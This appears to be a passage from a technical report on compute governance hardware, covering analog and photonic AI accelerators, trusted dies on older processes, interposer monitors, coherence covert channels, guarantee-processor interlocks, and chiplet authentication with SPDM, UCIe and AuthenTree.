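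To multiply, a core turns each 8-bit input into a voltage pulse whose length represents its value. The cells pass current in proportion to their weights, and 256 ADCs beside the array measure the total currents. Digital circuits in the same core remove known errors from the readings, apply a simple nonlinear function if the network needs one, and can send the result to a neighbouring core. The chip reaches 63.1 trillion operations per second in its fast mode and 16.1 trillion in a more precise mode. IBM used the more precise mode for all its accuracy experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the chip classified 92.81% correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software.

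IBM calibrates the ADCs once, to compensate for small manufacturing differences, and stores the settings on the chip. They stay valid when the owner loads a different network. Drift needs repeated attention, because a cell's conductance falls over time. Le Gallo and colleagues describe the fall as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^−ν

where G(t₀) is the conductance at a reference time t₀ and ν is a number that varies slightly from cell to cell. If ν were 0.05, a cell would have about 70% as much conductance a day after writing as it had after one minute. Multiplying all of a core's results by 1.44 would correct this on average. But a cell with ν = 0.04 would then be about 8% too high, and one with ν = 0.06 about 7% too low. The rescaling therefore removes only part of the error, and the chip's weights are about as precise as digital weights of three to four bits.

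HERMES still depends on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) on the test board for overall control and for carrying data from one layer of the network to the next. The board also supplies the reference voltages and currents. IBM plans to move the transfers between layers onto the chip in later designs, so this dependence comes from the prototype rather than from analog computing itself.

Capacity is a harder limit. A language model with 7 billion weights would need about 1,700 HERMES chips to hold them all at once. With fewer chips, other hardware would have to store the remaining weights and write them to the chips when needed, which would be very slow with this kind of memory.

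| Machine | Dies | Process | Precision | Reported speed | Control electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 2 | 90 nm photonic, 14 nm electronic | 8-bit | 1 billion vectors per second | On a separate die |
| PACE | 2 | Two different processes | 1-bit inputs, 8-bit thresholds | About 3 nanoseconds per multiplication | On a separate die |
| Lightmatter's 2025 processor | 6 | 12 nm control dies | 16-bit format, with a coarser analog step | 65.5 trillion operations per second | Digital control on separate dies, analog circuits apparently on the photonic dies |
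| HERMES | 1 | 14 nm | 8-bit inputs and outputs, weights equivalent to 3–4 bits | 16.1–63.1 trillion operations per second | Mostly on the compute die, with an FPGA for overall control |

### Digital accelerators on older processes

A digital accelerator represents numbers in bits throughout, so its arithmetic needs no converters, its weights don't drift, and small temperature changes don't alter its results. It still has to store and load weights, schedule the work and move data, but the compute die's own process can make the ordinary logic and memory that do this. The 14 nm electronic die in Mars already has memory, a scheduler and outside connections in 50 square millimetres, and a designer could add digital multipliers to a die like that. An older process can make all these circuits, but they are larger and less efficient.

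*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists one commercial example, Akida, a 28 nm digital chip for small devices that uses milliwatts and can do some learning on the chip. It is a system on a chip, so the processor and its supporting circuits share one die. Akida is far too small to train a large model. A data-centre accelerator on an older process would probably keep most of its weights in separate memory chips and take its instructions from a host processor, but both are standard parts and neither has to be in the accelerator's package.

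A machine built around a digital accelerator is already complete without a trusted die, but one built around a photonic die needs a companion die anyway, and a trusted die could take over some of that companion's work. Whether withholding that work would stop an uncooperative owner is a separate question.

### Which functions could move

How often a function runs largely determines whether another die could do it. Mars takes in 64 8-bit numbers every nanosecond, or 512 gigabits per second, and produces results at a similar rate. If those numbers had to pass through a trusted die over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, the machine would run at about 1/500 of its normal speed. Moving the analog-to-digital converters out of HERMES would be harder still, because the chip has 16,384 of them and each would need its own analog connection to the other die.

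Drift correction, by contrast, needs very little data. HERMES needs one correction factor per core, so a trusted die could occasionally send the 64 numbers over almost any link. Calibration settings are also small. If each of the 16,384 ADCs needed 32 bits, sending the whole set would take about half a millisecond at 1 gigabit per second, and the chip needs it only once.

Weight loading could be easy or difficult to move to a trusted die, depending on how often the chip needs new weights. The trusted die could send all of HERMES's weights, at 8 bits each, in about 0.03 seconds, and the chip might then use them for months. Mars holds only 4,096 weights at a time, so a large model would need new ones constantly. Each set would take 33 microseconds to send over the same link, in which time the photonic die could process 33,000 vectors. Zhu and colleagues note that the attention step in transformers,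 the networks behind most language models, multiplies matrices that change with the input. Some of the numbers that act as weights therefore cannot stay in place even on a very large chip.

Lightmatter made its control dies at 12 and 14 nm, while Williams and colleagues had in mind a trusted factory at 65 or 90 nm. A die from such a factory would need far more area for the same memory and logic, so it could more easily take over a few slow functions than replace a whole control die.

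The last column of the table is inferred from these data rates and the circuits' current locations, since nobody seems to have tried moving the functions to a trusted die.

| Function | Where it happens now | Could a second die do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying light | Laser outside both dies in PACE | Already separate |
| Storing weights before use | Electronic die in Mars | Already on a second die |
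| Scheduling the work | Electronic die in Mars and PACE; partly an FPGA for HERMES | Already on a second die or chip |
| Moving data between layers | FPGA for HERMES | Already on a second chip, though IBM plans to bring it onto the compute die |
| Converting inputs and outputs | Electronic die in PACE; compute die in HERMES | Already on a second die in PACE; heavy loss of speed for HERMES |
| Nonlinear functions and scaling | Electronic die in Mars; compute die in HERMES | Already on a second die in Mars; heavy loss of speed for HERMES |
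| Supplying calibration settings | Compute die in HERMES | Could move |
| Calculating drift corrections | One factor per core in HERMES | Could move |
| Sending new weights | Electronic die in Mars; test system for HERMES | Could move to a slow trusted die if the model fits on the compute die; otherwise heavy loss of speed |
| Stabilising photonic components | Dedicated circuits in Lightmatter's 2025 processor | Target settings could move; constant corrections probably could not |
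| Holding weights during a multiplication | Compute die in Mars and HERMES | Heavy loss of speed |

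## What a trusted die can see and stop from different positions

A trusted die could inspect traffic without taking over any of the compute die's supporting work. What it can observe depends on where the integrator puts it. In some positions it receives only what the compute die reports, and in others the data has to pass through it. Researchers have described monitors in four positions, mostly for ordinary processors or whole circuit boards rather than AI packages.

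| Position of the trusted die | What it can observe | What it can block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the compute die, on a management bus | Power use, and whatever the compute die reports | Nothing, unless it also controls power or reset | Very little |
| Stacked on the compute die | Internal signals that the compute die's designer exposes | Signals that the designer routes through the stack | Changes to the compute die, and trapped heat |
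| Beneath the dies, as an active interposer | All traffic between dies | Any transfer between dies | More power, and a trusted factory for the interposer |
| On the input-output path | All traffic on the links it controls | Any transfer on those links | Circuits that keep up with the links |

### Beside the compute die on a management bus

Most server boards have a baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors the hardware and can restart it. A trusted die could do a similar job inside the package over a slow bus. *Part II*, the technical report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers replacing a plug-in version of this controller with one that enforces governance rules. This controller would be easy to replace because it already receives power readings and the accelerator's speed hardly depends on it.

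The bus needs little capacity. Reading ten 64-bit activity counters 100 times a second takes 64 kilobits per second. But the compute die supplies the counts, and a Trojan in that die could halve all of them before they reach the bus.

The trusted die can check these reports only against quantities it measures itself, and power is probably the most useful of them. Petrie and Aarne say that power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes, and a prototype of their system uses them. If an accelerator reports that it was idle for an hour but drew 650 watts throughout, the report is false. Power is less useful for identifying what the accelerator was doing, since an authorised training run and an unauthorised one could both draw 650 watts.

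A faster connection might let the trusted die read the accelerator's memory. Nvidia lets other companies' devices do this, but the data passes through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake it. They also say that Nvidia's protection for confidential workloads blocks these reads. Copying 80 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take almost 11 minutes, and the accelerator would have overwritten much of the memory by then. Small random samples would be more practical, at 8 milliseconds per megabyte.

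A die in this position can't hold back any data. It can instruct the compute die to slow down, but a malicious compute die would ignore the instruction. A wire that controls the accelerator's power or reset would let the trusted die force the accelerator to stop, at least until the owner bypassed the wire.

### On top of the compute die

Many useful signals never leave the compute die. An accelerator might load a block of weights once and use it thousands of times, but a monitor outside the die would see only the loading. In 2010 Valamehr and colleagues proposed stacking a security monitor on a commodity processor, with connections that tap the processor's internal signals or reroute them through the monitor. On an AI accelerator, such a monitor could count how often the multipliers are busy and, when a licence runs out, cut a signal they need.

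Nabeel and colleagues explain in *2.5D Root of Trust* that this approach is weak because the taps are part of the commodity processor. Whoever designs or makes that processor can change them. A hostile foundry could connect the "multiplier busy" tap to a dummy circuit that switches on half as often as the real multipliers, and the monitor would record only half of their activity. It could also add a second path around a rerouted signal. According to Nabeel and colleagues, Valamehr's team acknowledged this limitation. A stacked monitor is therefore a reasonable defence against malicious software on a processor that has not been tampered with, but a weak one against the foundry that made the processor.

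Stacking also has practical drawbacks. The compute die's designer has to leave room for the taps, so the trusted die can't be added without the designer's cooperation. The trusted die also obstructs heat leaving a chip that may draw hundreds of watts. Stacking on an analog die is probably harder still, because a tap on a wire that adds up currents could disturb the sum.

### Beneath the dies, as an active interposer

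In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) put the security circuits and all the wiring between chiplets in an active interposer under the chiplets, instead of relying on taps. A chiplet can communicate with other chiplets only through the interposer, no matter how its maker has changed it. The same team describes a later, more detailed version in *2.5D Root of Trust*.

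In their system, processor cores on some chiplets share memory on others. When a core wants to write to memory, the request goes through these steps:

1. The core sends an address and a value down into the interposer.
2. The interposer attaches the core's identity number. The core cannot choose this number, because the circuit that adds it is on trusted silicon.
3. The bus takes the request to a transaction monitor in front of the memory chiplet that contains the address.
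4. The monitor checks whether any stored policy allows this core to write to this address.
5. It also checks whether a policy forbids the core to write this particular value there.
6. If the request passes both checks, the monitor forwards it to the memory. Otherwise the monitor drops it, returns an error to the core and alerts a trusted control processor, which is also in the interposer.

An address policy contains an identity number, a 32-bit address A, a 32-bit mask M, and a permission to read, write or both. It covers the range

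start = A AND (NOT M), end = A OR M

where the operations apply to each binary digit. If A is 4,096 and M is 255, the policy covers addresses 4,096 to 4,351. The monitor blocks any request that matches no policy. It takes equally long to allow a request as to refuse it, so a malicious core can't use timing to find out whether an address is protected or merely unused. The address check adds no clock cycles, and the value check adds one cycle to the transfers it covers.

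The layout alone prevents a chiplet from eavesdropping on two others, impersonating one of them, or altering and diverting their messages, because the chiplet has no wires to those messages and no control over its own identity number. The monitors handle the remaining attack, in which a chiplet requests memory it should not have.

The researchers simulated three such attacks on the later version. In the first, several cores computed parts of a Fourier transform, and core 2 tried to overwrite the address where core 1 had stored its result. Core 2 had permission for the addresses on either side, but the monitor blocked the write. The 2019 paper describes the same attack as a way for a core to hide its own wrong answer from a cross-check. In the second, a core tried to copy a secret key into shared memory, and in the third, a core tried to clear a marker showing that another core was using a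 shared resource. The monitors blocked both.

The test against the key is less convincing than the others. The monitor checks for one specific value, and may compare only part of it. If a Trojan inverted every digit of the key before writing it, the policy would probably let the inverted key through.

### What the interposer costs and what it leaves out

The test system has 64 ARM Cortex-M0 cores, which are very small processors for simple devices, on four chiplets of 16 cores each. Four more chiplets provide 1 megabyte of memory each. The researchers used a commercial 65 nm process for the chiplets, to represent an advanced but untrusted factory, and a 90 nm process for the later interposer, to represent an older, trusted one. They wrote the circuits, simulated the attacks and laid out the whole system with commercial design software. Neither paper reports a manufactured chip.

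| Design | Interposer process | Shortest clock cycle | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, without monitors | 65 nm | 10.5 ns | 347 mW |
| 2019, with monitors | 65 nm | 12.6 ns | 396 mW |
| 2019, with monitors | 90 nm | 17.2 ns | 450 mW |
| Later version, without monitors | 90 nm | 9.72 ns | 266 mW |
| Later version, with monitors | 90 nm | 9.83 ns | 301 mW |

In the 2019 version, the monitors lengthened the clock cycle by 20% at 65 nm, and the older process lengthened it further. In the later version they add only 1.1%, probably largely because that design splits long signal paths into shorter steps. Programs could still slow down by more than 1.1%, because the extra steps can add cycles. Power rises by about 13% and the area of the logic by 9%. The interposer doesn't get larger, because the chiplets above it determine its size.

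These figures are for monitors with 16 address policies and 16 value policies each. Doubling the number of policies roughly doubles most of the overhead, so 128 of each kind would need about eight times as much extra circuitry. AI governance might not need many policies. For example, a rule that lets one compute die use a certain block of memory until its licence expires takes only one or two.

The speed is further from what an AI accelerator needs. With a 9.83-nanosecond cycle, one monitor runs at about 102 million cycles a second and, at 32 bits per cycle, handles about 3.3 gigabits per second. The design was only meant to demonstrate the idea on small processors. A wider and faster one is certainly possible, but the overheads in the table can't be assumed to apply to it.

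Governance also can't rely on the design's assumption that the user is honest and makes no physical attacks. An external unit loads programs and has privileged access to the interposer, so an owner who has that unit could probably install policies that allow everything. The later paper mentions that cryptography could protect this access. Governance would require that protection, and the relying party, not the owner, would have to sign the policies.

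Even with honest policies, traffic is an unreliable measure of computation. Suppose a compute die loads a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 8-bit weights, or 16.8 megabytes, and multiplies it by one vector. If it keeps the weights loaded and multiplies them by 1,000 vectors instead, the arithmetic increases a thousandfold, but the vectors and results add only about 8 megabytes of traffic. A monitor that counted bytes would report an increase of about 50%. Identifying which addresses held weights and which held inputs could make the estimate much more accurate, but only if the compute die used those addresses as declared.

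Both papers also discuss a design closer to the trusted die described here, in which the interposer contains only wires and a separate security chiplet sits at the centre of them. They give two reasons for using an active interposer instead. The security chiplet could become a bottleneck for all the other chiplets, and both the chiplet and the interposer would need trusted manufacturing. The bottleneck matters less in a package with one compute die than in a system with eight chiplets. The interposer would still need trusted manufacturing, since whoever makes the wiring could add a connection that bypasses the trusted die. A possible compromise is a small active bridge under the edges of neighbouring dies, similar to an existing Intel packaging technology. The trusted factory would then make only the bridge.

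### Leaks through cache-coherence messages

An interposer that checks every memory request can still carry unauthorised messages. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with cache coherence, which keeps multiple copies of the same data consistent. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in a small local memory, its cache. Before a core changes data, the hardware tells the other cores to discard their old copies. In the system the researchers studied, this notice can go to every chiplet, including those without permission to read the data.

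The notice contains only an address, but a program can choose which addresses it uses. A spy program on one chiplet writes to one group of addresses to send a 1 and to another group to send a 0. It cycles through enough addresses that each write triggers a new notice. A Trojan on another chiplet records the notices and decodes the bits. Every request is legal, so the address checks in the earlier interposer design would not stop them.

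In simulation, the attack sent 128 bits in 28.9 microseconds, or about 4.4 million bits per second (the paper gives 4.22 Mbps, which matches if a megabit is 1,048,576 bits). At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would leak in about three and a half hours.

Chacon and colleagues propose checkers in the interposer that understand coherence messages. They divide the memory into 64 regions and store two bits for each chiplet and region, which record whether the chiplet has read access, read and write access, or no access. Checkers where the chiplets connect reject any message with a false identity or a forbidden request and stop the whole system. Other checkers, beside the memory controllers, intercept notices sent to a chiplet with no access to the region and answer on its behalf, so the Trojan receives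 nothing from the spy. Answering for such a chiplet is safe because it can't have a copy to discard. The permission tables take up 1.5 kilobytes in total.

The checkers slowed standard test programs by about 4% on average. A speech-recognition program slowed the most, by 27%, because 68% of its requests to the second-level cache missed and had to go out through the interposer. An AI accelerator that streams weights from memory also sends much of its traffic outside the die, so its slowdown may be closer to the worst case than to the average. More buffering in the network reduced the average slowdown to about 2%. These results, too, come only from simulation, with chiplets at 1 GHz and an interposer at 250 MHz to represent its older process.

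Coherence leaks matter less in a package with a single compute die because there is no second chiplet to receive the message. They could matter if a package had several untrusted dies and an agreement limited which of them could work together. An owner who controls both ends of some other permitted connection can leak data the same way, by encoding it in the order or timing of ordinary requests, and a monitor that checks only permissions will let it pass.

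### The guarantee processor and its interlock

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees put the checks at the edge of the accelerator, where data enters and leaves. A guarantee processor runs the governance rules, and a secure enclosure surrounds both it and the accelerator. In the earlier *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) prefer a separate chip for the processor because it is easier to audit and reuse. However, smugglers could divert accelerators before anyone adds the second chip, unless each accelerator is designed to run only with its paired chip.

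Petrie and Aarne mention a standalone chiplet as one form of guarantee processor, which makes this the published proposal closest to a trusted die in the same package. The processor could be a passive observer, but they recommend an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. The interlock could be

- a circuit block on the accelerator die;
- a chiplet near that die;
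- part of the accelerator's memory;
- a separate relay or switch on the network.

The interlock has to keep up with the traffic, but the guarantee processor can be slower. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider ideal, the processor can read a buffer in the data path and control the encryption hardware, while other circuits handle the traffic at full speed. In an easier version, the processor can only read the buffer. A die made on an older process could more easily serve as the guarantee processor than as the whole interlock, but the relying party would then also have to trust the faster circuits.

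By encrypting data, the guarantee processor can limit which accelerators work together. Suppose an agreement allows a company to connect up to 1,000 accelerators for one job. The company declares its network, and each guarantee processor submits the list of accelerators it will send data to for approval by an outside authority. It then generates a temporary key, sends the key only to the approved accelerators and encrypts all outgoing data with it. An accelerator outside the approved group could still receive the data, but could not decrypt it. The authority would also know the layout of the whole cluster, which matters because a single accelerator in a huge training run does much the same matrix multiplications as one in a permitted job.

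The processors could also keep a running total for a training run. Each result would carry a signed receipt for the number of operations used to produce it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, and an accelerator receives two partial results with receipts for 6 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³. Combining them would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁴, so the interlock would block it. The receipts are only as accurate as each processor's count of its own accelerator's operations, and monitoring only the accelerator's inputs and outputs can't guarantee that count.

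For existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. But much of the traffic between accelerators never reaches the card. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators through a separate, faster network called NVLink, and the cards handle only the traffic that leaves the rack. An interlock on the cards would miss all traffic among those 72 accelerators, which are enough to run a substantial job.

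There is no complete version of the system to test. The 2024 report describes work on a proof of concept that uses off-the-shelf parts and costs under $5,000 a unit, with the AI processor accounting for most of the cost. The report says this prototype is not meant to satisfy all the security requirements.

### How much traffic a small older die could police

A modern network card handles up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne put the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100 at about 3 terabytes per second, 30 times as much. They put NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second and PCIe, the standard connection to the host computer, at 128.

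A trusted die running at 250 MHz, the speed that Chacon and colleagues assume for an older process, would have to take in all the traffic, encrypt it and send it on. AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, so the die would need enough encryption circuits to process all the blocks that arrive in each clock cycle. It would also need contacts for data to enter and leave. In the table, each contact is assumed to carry 2 gigabits per second, with contacts 50 micrometres apart, and the extra contacts for power are not counted.

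| Path | Traffic | Bits per cycle | AES blocks per cycle | Area for contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | 100 GB/s | 3,200 | 25 | 2 mm² |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 4,096 | 32 | 2.6 mm² |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 28,800 | 225 | 18 mm² |
| H100 memory | 3,000 GB/s | 96,000 | 750 | 60 mm² |

The network and PCIe paths look feasible for a small die, although running 25 encryption circuits at once would still take serious design work. The memory path does not look feasible, because its contacts alone would need more area than the whole 50-square-millimetre electronic die in Lightmatter's Mars, and every memory access would have to wait for the trusted die. Petrie and Aarne make the same point by estimating that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own, compared with about 0.5% for PCIe.

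Checking only addresses or headers takes less work, but it widens the gap between the network and memory paths. If network packets contain 4,096 bytes each, about 24 million arrive every second, and the die has ten cycles to examine each header. If memory transfers contain 64 bytes each, about 47 billion arrive every second, or nearly 190 per cycle, so the die would need nearly 190 transaction monitors working in parallel.

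Random checks are another way to save work. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, every block carries what looks like a signature, but only some of the signatures are real. The sending and receiving processors share a secret that determines which ones are real, and an attacker can't tell them apart. If the receiver effectively checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters 1,000 blocks goes undetected with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The die would then have to process only 8 gigabits per second of an 800-gigabit-per-second link. But the data is no longer confidential, and an attacker who alters a single block will usually go undetected. The scheme may be good enough to detect large-scale cheating, but not to enforce a rule on every transfer.

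Inspecting memory traffic is more realistic with a slower accelerator. For an older-process compute die with 100 gigabytes per second of memory traffic, it would take the same capacity as inspecting the network card in the table, so a small trusted die might be able to inspect both the compute die's memory and its outside connections. Mars also comes close to that range, since the vectors and results of its photonic die together match the PCIe row. Timing would be a harder problem than capacity, because four vectors would arrive in each cycle of a 250 MHz trusted die, and the photonic die would have to wait while the trusted die processed them. Giving the trusted die a copy of the traffic would avoid the wait, but it could then report a violation only after the multiplication had finished.

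## Authenticating the connection between the two dies

A trusted die can count and block the traffic that reaches it, but this helps only if it is connected to the right chip. Authentication can support three separate claims about the connection:

- identity: the die at the other end of the link is the registered compute die;
- integrity: the messages come from that die, and nobody has altered, replayed or removed any of them;
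- exclusivity: nothing else is attached, so the compute die has no link that avoids the trusted die, and no other die shares its work.

Suppose an owner has a registered accelerator with a trusted die and buys a faster accelerator from a smuggler. Replacing the registered compute die with the smuggled one would violate identity. Editing the registered compute die's activity counts on their way to the trusted die would violate integrity. Leaving the compute die and its messages alone but passing its work to the smuggled accelerator would violate exclusivity, which is much harder to establish than identity or integrity.

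The table shows which claims the main methods support if the owner acts alone. A hostile foundry weakens several of the answers.

| Method | Identity | Integrity | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and signatures | Yes | Yes, for messages under a session key | No |
| Shared key from assembly | Yes | Yes, for messages under a session key | No |
| AuthenTree | Yes, at the moment of the check | No | No |
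| Physical fingerprint of the compute die | Usually, with some errors | No | No |
| Physical fingerprint of the link | Partly | No | Partly, for devices attached to that link |

### A certificate-based exchange under SPDM

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that lets hardware components authenticate each other and then communicate securely. DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing hardware, maintains SPDM and published the latest version, 1.4, in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). According to CHIPS Alliance's introduction to the standard, *SPDM*, it can run over many kinds of connection, including insecure ones.

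If the compute die has a private key, the trusted die can authenticate it roughly as follows:

1. The trusted die asks for the compute die's certificate, in which the manufacturer states that a certain public key belongs to that die. The trusted die checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate and checks that the die is the one it expects.
2. The trusted die sends a fresh challenge, as the SHIELD server does to prevent replays, together with a temporary public key.
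3. The compute die creates a temporary key pair of its own. It then uses its permanent private key to sign a record of the exchange, including the challenge and both temporary public keys.
4. The trusted die checks this signature. Each die combines its own temporary private key with the other die's temporary public key, and both arrive at the same session key.
5. Each later message carries a sequence number and an authentication tag, a short code that the sender computes from the message, its number and the session key. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two differ.

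Anyone can copy a certificate, so step 1 proves little without the signature in step 3.

The session key in step 4 can come from simple arithmetic. Suppose both dies know the numbers 5 and 23. The trusted die picks the secret number 3 and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The compute die picks 9 and sends the remainder of 5⁹, which is 11. The trusted die then finds the remainder of 11³, and the compute die finds the remainder of 10⁹. Both get 20, which serves as the session key. An eavesdropper sees 10 and 11 but neither secret. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could try every possibility, so real exchanges use very large numbers or a related calculation on elliptic curves.

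Integrity depends on the tags in step 5. Suppose the compute die reports four million operations, and a device on the link changes this to two million. Without the session key, the device has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing a correct 128-bit tag. It can't replay yesterday's lower count either, because the sequence number would be wrong. The tags add little overhead for reports like these. A hundred 64-byte reports a second with 16-byte tags need only 64 kilobits per second. Protecting all the data that enters and leaves an accelerator would need the much larger encryption circuits that an interlock requires.

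SPDM verifies that a component holds the right private key, which doesn't prove that the component is a particular die. A compute die manufacturer colluding with the owner could put the same key into many dies, or give the owner a copy to use in software. SPDM can also carry a summary of the firmware that a component is running, but a malicious compute die could send whatever summary the trusted die expects. The exchange is therefore strong protection against an owner acting alone, but weak if the compute die's manufacturer is helping the owner.

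SPDM also lets the compute die authenticate the trusted die. If the compute die's maker is honest, this stops an owner from attaching a counterfeit trusted die that always grants permission. DMTF (2025) has announced another specification that lets a device check whether the sender of a request is authorized to use a protected function. A trusted die could use it to accept a new policy from a regulator and refuse one from the owner.

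A large enough quantum computer could break the usual signatures and key exchanges, which matters for a chip that may run for many years with the same permanent key. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists three algorithms designed to resist such an attack: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. These algorithms take more data than the usual ones. For example, a common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, while a signature from the middle-strength version of ML-DSA is 3,309. Over an 800-megabit-per-second link, sending the longer signature takes about 33 microseconds instead of 0.6, which hardly matters if the dies authenticate each other once per startup.

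In February 2026 the SPDM specifications also became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). This could make them easier to write into an agreement between states.

### Pairing by a shared key

A manufacturer can also give two dies a shared secret key when it assembles them. Apple already does this in iPhones with a fingerprint sensor, where the sensor and the Secure Enclave, the phone's security processor, share a key unique to that pair. They use it to exchange random numbers and derive a session key, so the main processor can carry fingerprint data from the sensor to the Secure Enclave without being able to read it.

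A package could use the same method, with the trusted die in the role of the Secure Enclave. The compute die would need only a symmetric cipher such as AES, which takes far less circuitry than public-key signatures. SRI fitted AES onto a SHIELD dielet, so even a small or older compute die could probably include it. SPDM also has a mode for shared keys, so designers would not need to invent a new protocol.

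With SHIELD, anyone who can check a reply can also forge one. Pairing mostly avoids this problem because only the two dies need the shared key, and the trusted die can sign its reports to the relying party with a separate private key. However, whoever installs the shared key could keep a copy.

Pairing also ties the trusted die to one compute die. A genuine fingerprint sensor from another iPhone doesn't work as a replacement, because it has the wrong key. Similarly, an owner couldn't move a trusted die to another genuine accelerator of the same model. Certificates can also tie the two dies together if the trusted die permanently records its partner's public key. Either way, a legitimate repair that replaces one of the dies requires someone with the authority to pair the new die with the remaining one.

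Attackers have intercepted traffic on the buses that connect processors to separate security chips, so neither die should send a secret key over the link unencrypted.

### What the UCIe standard specifies

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for connecting chiplets from different companies. It could save the designer of a trusted die from developing a new link for every compute die, but the companies that use it have to provide much of the security themselves.

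The original 2022 version of UCIe relied on the protections of PCIe and of CXL, a related connection standard. Vashistha and colleagues observe that it did not set security policies for the package as a whole. The UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023) set out a more complete plan. A main die, the anchor, would contain a root of trust that measures and attests the other chiplets. Every other chiplet would contain a smaller root of trust to manage its own keys and enforce the policies that the anchor sends. The consortium listed counterfeit chiplets, altered firmware and probing of the links among the threats.

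This is close to what a trusted die needs, with the trusted die as the anchor. But it assumes that each chiplet has its own small root of trust, which an analog or photonic die may lack and a hostile foundry could compromise. The consortium wanted the management features to be extremely small and to work without a processor in every chiplet, so even an ordinary chiplet may have little room for a full SPDM exchange.

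UCIe 2.0, released in August 2024, added a management network. One component, the management director, finds and configures the other chiplets and serves as the network's root of trust (Das Sharma, *UCIe 2.0 Specification*). The network can use the sideband, a slow separate channel that needs four contacts and carries 800 megabits per second in each direction. Dixit and Negi (2025), in *Mastering UCIe 2.0*, add that the management packets enforce access controls and that their testing software can make any chiplet the security director. But a chiplet can comply with UCIe 2.0 without any of the management features, which are optional.

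Version 3.0 followed in August 2025. Rea and Choudhary (2025), in *UCIe 3.0 Specification*, describe several features that would be useful to a trusted die:

- The director can load firmware into chiplets that have no storage of their own.
- The sideband can now reach 100 millimetres instead of 25, so the director can have a direct link to every chiplet. Messages then don't have to pass through an untrusted neighbour.
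- An urgent message can interrupt ordinary sideband traffic and arrive within about 60 nanoseconds.
- Shared wires can signal every chiplet to slow down or shut down.

Their list of new features includes no authentication or encryption. One is a continuous mode for data from analog-to-digital and digital-to-analog converters, which might suit a photonic compute die. This mode uses parity, a simple check that catches accidental errors. An attacker who changes the data can also recalculate the parity, so the designer would still have to add authentication tags.

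SPDM could run over UCIe, but the combination may not be fully standardised. SPDM messages often travel inside another DMTF protocol, MCTP, and DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM over MCTP Binding Specification* (2025) covers that step. DMTF and the UCIe consortium jointly planned to release specifications in 2024 for carrying MCTP over the UCIe sideband (DMTF, 2024), but none seems to have been published.

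There also seems to be no 2026 revision of UCIe. Electronic Design's *On-Package Chiplet Innovations with UCIe* (2026) treats 3.0 as the current version. Products lag behind the specification. AMD (2026) describes configurable chips that, as of August 2026, support UCIe 1.1, which predates the management network.

### AuthenTree and other chiplet protocols

With SPDM or a shared key, the trusted die decides alone whether to accept the compute die. AuthenTree, from Tashdid and colleagues, spreads the decision over several chiplets so that a single compromised one can't approve a counterfeit. It works in four stages:

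1. Each chiplet has a secret signature, preferably from a PUF. It combines the signature with a fresh random number and puts them through SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns data of any length into 256 bits.
2. A group of verifying chiplets authenticate each other. Each holds only a share of the secret information needed to check the others.
3. The group checks each remaining chiplet together, using multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs. A set number of them must take part for the check to succeed.
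4. If a chiplet fails, other verifiers test it again over different wires. A chiplet that fails on every route is probably counterfeit, while failures on only one route suggest a fault in the interposer.

Tashdid and colleagues report that AuthenTree adds as little as 0.48% to a chiplet's area and takes less than a microsecond. Both figures come from design software. The researchers wrote the circuit in a hardware description language and used a synthesis program to estimate its size and power for a 14 nm process at 1 GHz. They also used software for configurable chips, but they do not report making a chip.

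The 0.48% figure is the lowest of five results. The circuit always takes up about 7,000 square micrometres, so the percentage depends on the size of the chiplet. It is 0.48% of the largest processor in the test and 2.02% of the smallest. All five processors are far smaller than a data-centre accelerator, and on a 50-square-millimetre die the same circuit would take up 0.014%.

The speed claim is less informative. SHA-256 takes 96 clock cycles, or 96 nanoseconds at 1 GHz, and the paper's timing diagram adds a single round to combine the results. This seems to leave out the time to read the PUF, send messages between chiplets and carry out a full multi-party computation. A later paper from the same group gives a time of 5 to 30 microseconds for one such computation between two parties. That would still be fast enough for a check at every start, so the doubtful figure is only a minor weakness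 in the case for the design.

The security tests are also narrow. Tashdid and colleagues changed bits in the input to SHA-256, or left out one verifier's share, and found that the output changed completely. Any correct SHA-256 circuit behaves this way, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the protocol. Tashdid and colleagues also exclude Trojans inside the chiplets.

AuthenTree would add little to a package with one trusted die and one compute die, because the trusted die would be the only verifier. It could help in a larger package if two rival states each supplied a verifying chiplet and both had to approve the compute die, but three verifiers from the same hostile foundry would be no more trustworthy than one.

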